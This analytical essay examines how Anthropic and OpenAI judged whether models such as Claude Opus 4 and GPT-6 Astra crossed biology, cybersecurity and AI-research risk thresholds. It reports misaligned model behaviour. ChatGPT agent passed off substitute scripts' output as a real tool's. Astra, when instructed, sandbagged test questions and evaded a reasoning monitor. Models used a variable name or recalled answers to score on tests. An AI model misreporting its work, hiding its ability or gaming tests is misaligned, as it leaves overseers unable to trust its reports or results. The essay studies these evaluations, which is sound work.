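The company Faculty.ai helped to build six computational tasks in analysing and engineering pathogens. The models scored clearly below the rule-out line on four, but many of their answers on the other two were above it. Anthropic discounted some of the high scores because the tasks were meant to test whether the models could work out something new, and the models could find answers in published research or remember them from training. Finally, one expert spent two days discussing weapon design with the models. Opus 4 gave the expert some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which had been far from ASL-4.

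Anthropic again relied mainly on comparison with Sonnet 3.7, but this time the comparison helped to rule out the higher level, ASL-4. Opus 4 was clearly better at the tasks relevant to novices but about the same at those relevant to experts. The ASL-4 threshold also required much greater ability, so tests too weak to show whether Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold could still give Anthropic confidence that it was below ASL-4. Even so, Anthropic described its work on the ASL-4 threat as preliminary, and it had not fully specified that level. The newsletter Obsolete objected that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3.

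Anthropic also had to rule out the ability to replace an entry-level AI researcher. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard programming problems, below the 50% cutoff. It exceeded the cutoff on another test, which involved writing a program to remove near-duplicate lines from a file, and Anthropic stopped using that test to rule out capabilities. All the Anthropic researchers surveyed agreed that the model could not do an entry-level researcher's job on its own.

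### What ASL-3 switched on

The most visible change was the addition of classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and Claude's answers as they are written and block a narrow range of biological weapons content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and harmless conversations. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences, because Anthropic expects a weapon-maker to need help over many conversations. Anthropic pays outside researchers to find such jailbreaks, watches criminal forums for them, and retrains the classifiers on new ones. It can exempt vetted organisations from the filters. Anthropic also added more than 100 security controls to stop attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Staff need a second person's approval to reach the weights, and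 the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them, so copying a large model would take a thief a long time. These controls aim to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or hackers working for a state that targets Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic has since changed the safeguards. In its February 2026 risk report, it wrote that it had put less emphasis on reviewing conversations after the fact because it had not found the results useful enough. It had also begun exempting individual employees of large organisations instead of whole organisations. One life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exempt employees.

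### From "cannot rule out" to "CB-1 capabilities"

Anthropic never announced that further testing had shown whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In September 2025 it still described the safeguards as precautionary and wrote that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people who have basic scientific training.

By February 2026, Anthropic required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that it judged, from automated tests, to have general ability similar to or greater than Opus 4's. The rule covered Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 stayed at ASL-2. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6 and reused the Opus 4 figures instead. It now reserved such trials for models below the frontier, where the results might show that a model needed less protection.

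Newer models had meanwhile exceeded more of the earlier cutoffs. The best scores on the two virology tasks were 0.89 and 0.912, both above the rule-in mark, and Opus 4.6 beat the human baseline on all four LAB-Bench tasks. Anthropic still reported "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its successors, for reasons that more of the same tests would not have resolved: it did not know how skilled an attacker would be, experts disagreed about tacit knowledge, and its tests could only imitate the dangerous work.

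The policy rewrite that month relabeled the threshold for known weapons CB-1. In June, Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities. It did the same in July in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say "with full confidence" whether any model passed the threshold, but that Opus 5 was broadly more capable than models it had "conservatively treated" as having the ability. It added that it may discuss the question in less detail when the necessary safeguards are already in place. This gives the company little reason to do the expensive work that a finding would need.

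The wording changed on 1 September, when Anthropic wrote in the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that "we judge that the model has CB-1 capabilities". This is worded as a finding, which goes further than treating a model as though it had those capabilities. Anthropic made the judgement, which also covered the separate threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty".

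The summary also describes CB-1 more loosely than Anthropic's July definition does, so a model could fit the summary's description without meeting the threshold. The summary refers to a model that could "meaningfully help" someone with basic training synthesise a known weapon. The July definition requires a model to give significant help in creating or obtaining a weapon and in deploying it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR still wrote that Anthropic "treats" the model as having the ability.

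Anthropic changed the wording but released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. It dropped the new wording for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which came out later that month, and went back to treating the model as having CB-1 capabilities.

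## Why has OpenAI treated its models as High in biology since ChatGPT agent?

In July 2025, two months after Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, OpenAI applied its safeguards for High models to ChatGPT agent. Earlier that year, it had released two systems it believed were close to the High threshold in biology, but had not classed either as High.

### Close to the threshold

OpenAI's *Deep research System Card*, from February 2025, covers an agent that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI rated the agent Medium for chemical and biological threats because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. A High model would be able to help novices create one. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of this and that it expected them to reach the High threshold in the near future.

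The test results were mixed. A version without safety measures answered 62% of a set of virology troubleshooting questions correctly, compared with a human average of 40%. No version of deep research scored above 28% on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can work out what went wrong in a laboratory protocol and how to fix it. The median score among 19 scientists with PhDs was 42%.

A High rating could have prevented OpenAI from releasing deep research. Under the rules at the time, OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated Medium or below with its safeguards in place. In April 2025, OpenAI replaced those rules with a framework that rates models on capability alone and allows the release of a High model with sufficient safeguards.

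OpenAI first applied the new framework to o3 and o4-mini. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither model reached High in any area. It also repeated, almost word for word, the company's February warning that its models were on the cusp of reaching High in biology.

A helpful-only version of o3 with web access scored 43% on ProtocolQA, just above the median scientist but well below the experts' consensus score of 54%. On a test of tacit knowledge, no model reached the consensus score of 80%, but all except the older o3-mini beat the 80th-percentile scientist's score of 63%. OpenAI believed that its models were nearly able to help novices and regarded its tests as a lower bound on ability, yet it concluded that o3 was below the High threshold. It would have struggled to show this with the evidence it had, so the decision fits the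 positive-evidence standard better than the rule-out standard.

In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, OpenAI wrote that it expected upcoming models to reach High, although o3 remained below that level. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios that he expected some of o3's successors to reach High, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. OpenAI conceded that its assessments relied on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make a weapon, but it did not think it acceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already added early versions of the new safeguards, including monitors that blocked unsafe answers about biology, to o3 and other models, and had used the experience to improve its human review.

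### What changed in July

ChatGPT agent, released on 17 July, combined deep research with Operator, an earlier agent that could use websites, and added a terminal for running code. OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it would treat the release as High as a precaution, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

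Test scores had barely moved since April. ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models on the virology questions and, like them, fell short of the consensus score on the tacit knowledge test. It got the highest score on ProtocolQA, but that was still below the median scientist's 42%. OpenAI had meanwhile lowered o3's ProtocolQA score from 43%, after doing more to remove the effect of answers that the model could find online. The published ProtocolQA scores were no stronger evidence for a High designation in July than in April, when OpenAI decided against one.

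ChatGPT agent's tools had changed more. Eight members of SecureBio tried a helpful-only version and found it about as good as o3 on tasks that did not require searching several sources, but better on those that did. They thought this gave it some new abilities that would be particularly useful to an attacker. On ten very hard questions that depended on searching the literature, ChatGPT agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, so the comparison favours the newer model. Two virologists also found that it could handle background knowledge, experimental design and practical help in a single request. It was less reliable with specialist software. When it could not install a tool for designing proteins, it wrote substitute scripts and passed off their output as the tool's.

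Seven outside experts then spent three to five hours each with the model. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would be particularly helpful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The clearest evidence of uplift was therefore for people with more experience than the novices OpenAI's High threshold concerns.

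OpenAI based its decision on the accumulation of small improvements. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and recent gains that might look minor individually could together take a model across it. If the company had only checked whether each new model was much better than the last, it might never have noticed a crossing. Anthropic had drawn the opposite conclusion in May, when it took Claude Sonnet 4's modest gain as a reason to keep the model at ASL-2.

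The change in verdict came mostly from a change in the standard of evidence, and less from new scores or better tools. Better tools gave OpenAI a reason to reassess the risk, but they did not produce evidence that novices could now succeed. The written framework was the same one OpenAI had used to clear o3. It has no default for doubtful cases, so the company could change its standard without changing the text. OpenAI's safeguards were also further along by July, which made a High designation easier to accept, though the company did not give that as a reason.

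The designation could be called overdue, since the argument about accumulated gains also applied to o3, and deep research had been able to search and combine sources since February. It could also be called overcautious, because OpenAI's own experts thought inexperienced users would still lack the necessary skills. The test results are compatible with either view.

Some readers took the precaution as a stronger claim than OpenAI had made. Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) implies in its headline that OpenAI had established an increase in risk.

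### The four tests behind the GPT-6 Astra decision

A year later, OpenAI was still treating new models as High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, treats all three models in the family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest to run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, gives detailed reasons for treating its next major model the same way.

OpenAI hypothesizes that novices struggle most with learning to work in a laboratory, especially with acquiring tacit knowledge and working out why experiments fail. It therefore uses four tests of those skills to assess models against the High threshold, alongside red-teaming, outside testing and earlier wet-lab studies, in which people do real laboratory work.

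The virology test has 322 questions from SecureBio. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, its estimate of how an expert at the 80th percentile would score. In 2025 OpenAI had used a version with one right answer per question, and even GPT-4o had beaten the human average on it.

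ProtocolQA has 108 questions, each about a serious error inserted into a published protocol, and the model has to answer in its own words. The threshold is 54%. OpenAI now describes this as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, though in its 2025 cards it called the same figure the consensus score.

For the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some answers are known only to people who have tried the procedure or who know others in the field. The threshold is 80%, the experts' consensus score, calculated by taking their most common answer to each question as the group's answer.

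The fourth test, TroubleshootingBench, draws on 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. They had to change several steps in any published protocol so that a model could not look it up. They wrote three questions about each protocol, 156 in all, each describing a mistake in carrying it out and the failed result. Twelve other experts took the test, and the 36.4% threshold is their 80th-percentile score.

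The table gives GPT-6 Astra's results. The raw score is the share of questions the model answered correctly. The refusal-adjusted score also counts refusals as correct.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | Yes, on both scores |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | No, on either score |
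| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | Only on the adjusted score |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | Yes, on both scores |

OpenAI concluded that the model was above the threshold on three of the four tests and should "precautionarily" be treated as High. On raw scores, it would have been above the threshold on only two.

### Counting refusals as correct answers

OpenAI trains its models to refuse or only partly answer some questions that could help both legitimate researchers and weapon-makers. A refusal scores the same as a wrong answer on a capability test, but an attacker who got around the refusals might get the correct answer. OpenAI therefore uses probes to identify refusals and counts them as successes, which gives an upper bound on what the model would score without refusals.

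The adjustment matters most on the tacit knowledge test, where Astra's raw score is equivalent to 38 correct answers out of 60 and its adjusted score to 54. The adjusted score counts as correct the 16 questions that the model refused or did not fully answer. Astra would have needed to get ten of those right to reach the threshold of 48. It got 38 of the other 44 right, or 86%, so it probably could have answered at least ten unless those questions were much harder for it.

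SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) handles refusals differently, calculating accuracy only on the questions that a model answers. By that method, Astra would score about 86% on the tacit knowledge test, still above the threshold, and the other three verdicts would stay the same. So the count of three does not depend on assuming that the model knew every answer it withheld.

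The number of tests counted depends on the choice of expert score. OpenAI set the threshold at the 80th percentile of experts for the other three tests, but used the higher consensus score for tacit knowledge. In 2025 it had put the 80th percentile on the tacit knowledge test at 63%. Astra's raw score of 63.33% would have met that threshold, and OpenAI could have counted three tests without adjusting anything.

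Refusal-adjusted scores are a poor guide to progress. A model that refused every question would score 100%, and a model that refused more often than its predecessor could score higher without being more capable. OpenAI found that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests. OpenAI attributed the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

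Refusal rates can also change quickly. SecureBio tested an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, on tasks about evading the screening of DNA orders. With OpenAI's separate classifiers switched off, the variant refused only 2.1% of requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request. If SecureBio had counted refusals as successes, the new variant would have scored 100% regardless of its ability, while the first variant's score would have depended almost entirely on its ability.

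Counting refusals as correct is more useful for ruling out that a model has reached a threshold than for showing that it has. If the model still scores below the threshold, refusals cannot explain why it fell short. If it scores above, that is weak evidence that it has the capability, because some of the credit is for answers it never gave.

A helpful-only version would avoid most of the problem. OpenAI used one for several of its tests of ChatGPT agent in 2025, and again in 2026 to test whether GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold in biology. The model scored below every cutoff in those 2026 tests. For the four High tests, OpenAI relied on the adjustment instead.

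### Saturated tests and unfinished laboratory work

The count of three tests out of four above the threshold may also overstate the evidence. OpenAI thinks the tacit knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench may be saturated, or close to it, and is considering retiring both. Strong models do so well on a saturated test that it no longer shows much difference between them. Astra's adjusted score of 90% on tacit knowledge was similar to those of earlier models. Without these two tests, OpenAI would have one result far above the threshold, in virology, and one below it, in ProtocolQA.

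ProtocolQA scores have changed little. OpenAI first reported 43% for the helpful-only o3 in April 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored between 41% and 45% in September 2026, depending on how refusals are counted. The figures are only roughly comparable because the versions and test conditions differ, but they show none of the rapid improvement that OpenAI's models made elsewhere. The test has only 108 questions, so the margin of error on the adjusted score of 45% is about nine points, and the top of that range just reaches the 54% threshold.

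A novice could benefit from a model that falls well short of a good scientist, so a low score on ProtocolQA does not show that Astra is safe. High scores on other tests don't establish what a novice could do in a laboratory, and OpenAI acknowledged that further wet-lab uplift studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". In June 2025 it was already investing in such studies, to see whether novices with AI help succeeded at harmless versions of the relevant tasks. Fifteen months later, it was still making the High designation as a precaution.

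SecureBio's own tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI included in the card, are inconclusive. The model got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on its virology test, but did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on questions about human pathogens and about six points worse on a test of rare expertise. It was better than Sol at working independently. A helpful-only version reproduced biological AI models from published papers at 83% of their original performance, compared with 69% for Sol. This sophisticated computational skill would probably help someone who already understood the field more than it would help a novice at a laboratory bench.

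### From "treating as" to "meets"

OpenAI described its biology decision in two ways in the GPT-6 Astra card. In the biology section, it wrote that it was "treating" Astra as High as a precaution. In the summary of its preparedness findings, it wrote that it had "determined that Astra reaches" the Critical level in cybersecurity and the High level in biology and chemistry. The summary used the same wording for both verdicts, although only the cybersecurity verdict was a finding that the model had the capability.

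OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, was similarly firm about the next generation. According to the summary of its preparedness assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined that both new models "meet" the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. The verb is not good evidence that OpenAI had since found what it lacked in 2025, because the company had used equally firm words in September to summarise a precautionary decision. Without that precedent, the statement would read as a positive finding, like Anthropic's statement in September that it judged its Mythos 5.1 model to have the corresponding ability.

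The new results were not clearly stronger either. Mowshowitz noted that scores on the High tests had fallen slightly. SecureBio found mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change in biological capabilities". GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on SecureBio's virology test, far above the expert baseline of 21.6%. That was roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but the newer model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on molecular biology.

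OpenAI also tried new kinds of tests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which Sequitur Research asked the model to run a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks. The model had to design the experiment, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. This is closer to practical work than answering written questions. But the simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which a novice is unlikely to have. OpenAI also had not yet set an indicative threshold for the test.

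Mowshowitz also worried about the lower scores because the models might recognise tests and deliberately do badly. In September, OpenAI had instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to hide its ability. The company had no evidence that Astra had done so in the biology tests, but the experiment makes a low score weaker evidence that a model is below a threshold.

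## Which thresholds are declared crossed only on positive evidence?

OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly asked for more evidence before declaring that a model has reached a higher threshold than a lower one. For example, OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra as High in biology without proof that it could help a novice make a weapon. In the same system card, it left Astra below Critical in biology, the next level up, although it was unsure where to set the cutoffs for the tests behind that rating. The main exception to this pattern is Astra's rating in cybersecurity.

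Both standards give the same verdict on a model that falls far short of a threshold, so a company shows which one it is using only when it says it is unsure whether a model has crossed.

### Critical ability in biology

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. OpenAI thinks such a project has several bottlenecks, including creative ideas and the design of a new pathogen. It evaluated Astra on design with four tests in which a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments. The experiments posed little danger and stand in for more dangerous work.

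The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics developed the first test, which concerns AAV, a small virus that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells. The model receives data on how well 5,000 variants of the virus assemble and pack their DNA, and has to predict the results for 1,100 others. In the second test, the model receives the effects of about half of 411 mutations on SHP2, a human protein, and predicts the effects of the rest. The third test covers three newly studied bat coronaviruses and 35 mammals' versions of ACE2, a protein that some coronaviruses attach to when they enter cells. The model has to rank how well the viruses get in. The fourth test follows bacteria-infecting viruses as they evolve over 30 days alongside small rings of DNA called plasmids. At each checkpoint, the model receives the data so far and predicts which mutations will appear next.

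The last three tests were new, and their data came from unpublished experiments, so Astra could not have looked up the answers. The table gives the best result from any version of Astra on each test.

| Test | Scoring | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAV packaging | Rank correlation; 1 is a perfect ranking | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| SHP2 function | Share of the variation that the predictions explain | 0.60 | 0.40 |
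| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Virus and plasmid evolution | Negative log-likelihood; lower is better | 9.40 | 12.58 |

Because no score passed its threshold, OpenAI concluded that Astra "does not need to be treated as Critical".

Part of this evidence is good. OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of Astra on the three new tests, so refusals cannot explain the low scores. On two of the tests, Astra scored almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, which had scored 0.529 on AAV and 0.43 on the coronavirus test. On SHP2 the score rose from 0.30 to 0.40, still well short of the threshold. The gap on the evolution test is larger than it looks. If the score is an average in natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra typically gave the mutations that occurred about one twenty-fourth of the probability that the threshold requires.

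The AAV result is closer to its threshold of 0.600. A freely available protein model, ESM-2, scores 0.288 with a simple method, and Astra's score is about three quarters of the way from there to the threshold. Whether Astra is far enough below the threshold depends on whether 0.600 is the right figure, and OpenAI calls it preliminary. For each of the other three tests, OpenAI wrote that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". It chose figures after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them. Under a strict rule-out standard, doubt about where the threshold should be would count against clearing a model. OpenAI cleared Astra by comparing its scores with the provisional thresholds.

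OpenAI had earlier treated ChatGPT agent as High, the lower threshold, despite two low scores. For Astra, it accepted four low scores as enough reason not to treat the model as Critical. Four low scores are stronger evidence than two, but the four tests also leave more of the threat unexamined.

OpenAI brought together 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders for a two-day workshop, which helped it settle on five bottlenecks for the Critical level: creative ideas, novel design, laboratory help, operational help and laboratory automation. All four tests fall under novel design. Low scores on them rule out Critical ability only if a model needs this kind of prediction to be dangerous, but an expert who already has design software might mainly want ideas or help in the laboratory. OpenAI was appropriately cautious, writing that low performance on the SHP2 test "may indicate limited Critical capabilities".

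One test that OpenAI was retiring shows how a low score can mislead. The model received five candidate proteins, exactly one of which would bind to a target, but was not told how many would. Astra scored 0.0%, below GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.6% and far below the old threshold of 30%, which would suggest that it was not dangerous. But someone who knew that there was one binder and picked blindly would have scored 20%, so the zero was probably due more to the missing information than to Astra's grasp of proteins. Some earlier versions of the model worked out the number of binders from a variable whose name included "single_true".

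The successor models received the same verdict in November. Mowshowitz saw small net progress on the Critical tests in OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 and doubted that the models deserved the designation, but was "not so confident that they don't". Mowshowitz would have worried more if OpenAI had not already rated the models Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had also begun to test for creative ideas. In one test that Turner describes, which uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. In another, the model has to invent new methods in computational biology, which OpenAI grades separately for novelty and accuracy. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

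### Astra in cybersecurity

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and in July it treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as High too. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded in August, after only a few days of internal tests, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the highest level of its framework. In its announcement, it described the evaluations as preliminary and gave no scores. It tightened its controls immediately, so it was applying the rule-out standard at that level.

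OpenAI then spent 25 days gathering evidence, partly from benchmarks. ExploitBench contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and a model gets credit for each step from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even on the lowest reasoning setting tested, but OpenAI suspected that it was partly relying on memory. In one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead exploited a different one that it recalled from its training. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens, the units of text that a model produces. It also found two unreported flaws and used them in its attacks.

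On another new test, Astra broke 10 of 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems, and Sol broke one. All but one of the flaws were previously unknown. On a test of working out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four attempts, and Sol solved 68.7%.

OpenAI's specialists also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system in a laboratory, the test that came closest to the wording of the threshold. The specialists could supervise for safety and check results but could not offer ideas or steer the research, because most attacks with AI so far have relied on a skilled person to keep the model away from dead ends. Astra got a goal, the source code, ordinary research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents, which were copies of itself that could work in parallel.

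After 29 hours, Astra had developed an attack on the browser that ran code outside the sandbox, the barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. The specialists found that this build of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

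This evidence is much more direct than OpenAI's evidence in biology, where it must infer what a novice could do from written questions. OpenAI still had to extrapolate somewhat, because the threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the specialists' tests covered two, although the flaws Astra found elsewhere make it less likely that those two were lucky choices. Astra also had the source code for both, which attackers often lack. An outside laboratory, Irregular, found new flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases with Astra but saw no success against fully hardened targets. OpenAI's verdict is still well supported, and later outside testing fits it. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests in a British government institute's hardest simulated network, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

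OpenAI used both standards here in turn. In August it brought in the stricter controls because it could not rule out that the threshold had been crossed, and evidence from the following weeks led OpenAI to conclude that it had. In biology, it has treated models as High for more than a year without concluding from clear evidence that any of them has crossed the threshold.

### AI that speeds up AI research

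OpenAI has never made a precautionary designation for AI research in its published cards. It rated every GPT-5.6 model, and GPT-6 Astra in September, below High in what it calls AI Self-Improvement, without the kind of doubt it had expressed about biology.

OpenAI tested Astra with five sets of tasks taken from research work. In the set closest to the company's own needs, Astra had to find the causes of 41 real faults in OpenAI experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Six of the tasks involved rediscovering misbehaviour in a model, or a faulty training environment, without a hint about what to look for. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41, which was below the indicative threshold. The other four sets covered writing fast code for OpenAI's own chips, training a small language model, improving an existing model and entering data science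 competitions. Astra beat Sol at training the small model, but OpenAI noted that this does not show it can run training at the scale of the company's leading systems.

The verdict changed eleven weeks later, on 17 November, when OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold and GPT-6.2 Sol did not (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). OpenAI explained in its launch post that High meant it had judged Astra's effect equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher an extra, highly capable research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. ptd (2026) quotes the post in *Pham_Truong_Dat's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

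Unlike OpenAI's firmly worded summaries of its precaution in biology, this statement includes a claim about the model's effect, which OpenAI can observe among its own staff. OpenAI also gave the rating only to the one of the two models that it believed had the ability, which suggests a finding rather than a precaution. Its precaution in biology covered even the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family.

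OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra its first externally released model to reach this level, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached it earlier. That matters more for this threshold than for most because a model that speeds up research has its main effect inside the company. A rating that appears with the public release could therefore come late. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit "for admitting this rather than dodging" but did not expect the extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough if they were ever really needed.

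In March 2025 Anthropic split its research threshold into two. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the upper one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. According to Anthropic's policy log, if a model crossed the lower threshold, the company would have to write an affirmative case identifying the most pressing risks from a model with goals of its own and explaining how it had reduced them.

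Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it was finding the threshold increasingly difficult to rule out. It may have believed that it had still ruled the threshold out, with less confidence than before. But the policy then in force put the burden of proof on the company, and similar doubts about weapons had led it to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4.

Anthropic did take part of the precaution that a crossing would have required, without declaring the threshold crossed. It published a sabotage report with the verdict, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5, and the report covered much of what an affirmative case would have covered.

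Two weeks later, in the rewritten policy of 24 February, Anthropic dropped AI R&D-4, the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work, and kept a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In the log, Anthropic describes the change as a comprehensive rewrite and does not connect it with the difficulty of clearing Opus 4.6, but the timing suggests they may be related. If models had kept improving and Anthropic had kept to its rule-out standard, it would probably have had to treat AI R&D-4 as reached within a few models. The new policy removed that problem because the remaining threshold was much higher.

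The change is defensible because the pace of progress is more closely tied to the risk of AI development running ahead of human control than a model's ability to do an entry-level researcher's job is. A company could automate a great deal of junior work and find that its progress still depended on computing power or a few senior people's ideas, in which case that risk would hardly have grown. The drawback is that a company can observe an acceleration only once it is under way, although Anthropic also counts an acceleration that it expects.

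Anthropic can in principle measure for itself whether the present test, a sustained doubling, has been met. In November it announced that it had met the threshold, a positive finding based on evidence that outsiders cannot easily check.

### Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, and Google's in-between wording

Anthropic's second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, covers models that could replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. Its equivalent under the older policy was the ASL-4 threshold. Anthropic ruled out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that threshold, mainly because the model was no better than its predecessor at expert work.

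Anthropic judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached CB-2, and it came to the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic admitted uncertainty about Mythos 5.1 on both weapons thresholds, but put the model above the lower one and below the higher one. Those verdicts are consistent if Anthropic chose the answer it thought more likely in each case, but the rule-out standard requires more than that. A model with a 30% chance of being able to replace a scarce weapons specialist is probably below CB-2, but that isn't enough to rule CB-2 out.

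Ruling out a crossing would be hard, because testers would have to compare the model with a specialist on work they could not safely carry out. They can measure whether a model beats experts' score on written tasks, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, but the result won't show whether a well-funded team could do the work without a specialist.

Google DeepMind uses a third wording. It has reported that some Gemini models may have reached one of its thresholds, which neither declares the threshold crossed nor rules it out. This wording suits a framework that already has an alert stage below its critical levels, but it is harder to interpret than OpenAI's August statement about Astra. OpenAI said in the same announcement that it was applying stricter controls because of its doubt, whereas readers cannot tell from "may have reached" alone whether Google DeepMind will act as if the model had crossed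 the threshold.

### Distance and cost

Perhaps the models are further from the higher thresholds. A model needs more ability to replace a leading specialist than to help a beginner, so doubtful cases should appear at the lower thresholds first. Astra's biology results fit this well, since three of its four scores were far from their thresholds and two had barely moved since the previous model. The cybersecurity case also fits, because OpenAI announced within days of the jump in Astra's results that it could not rule out Critical. If so, OpenAI might be applying the same standard to every threshold and finding more doubt at some than at others.

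A model's distance from the threshold explains Anthropic's verdicts less well. Anthropic found the threshold increasingly hard to rule out, which implies that its models were getting close, yet it still judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Distance also doesn't fully explain the verdict on Mythos 5.1, though the mismatch is smaller.

Safeguards at the higher thresholds are also more disruptive, at least the first time. OpenAI had already built its High safeguards for biology when it released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up little by designating them High. But for the first Critical designation, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release, held back a large training run until 28 August, and was still holding back some smaller experiments in September. It warned customers that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to hacking.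 The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* puts the computing overhead of the safety monitoring at 20%.

OpenAI made the designation anyway, accepting large costs because of a doubt. This is the best evidence against a simple version of the cost explanation, but it is weakened by the company's other reasons to spend the money. Agents running one of its cybersecurity tests had earlier compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its isolation and monitoring. Astra was not involved in that incident, but OpenAI was already meeting some of the designation's requirements.

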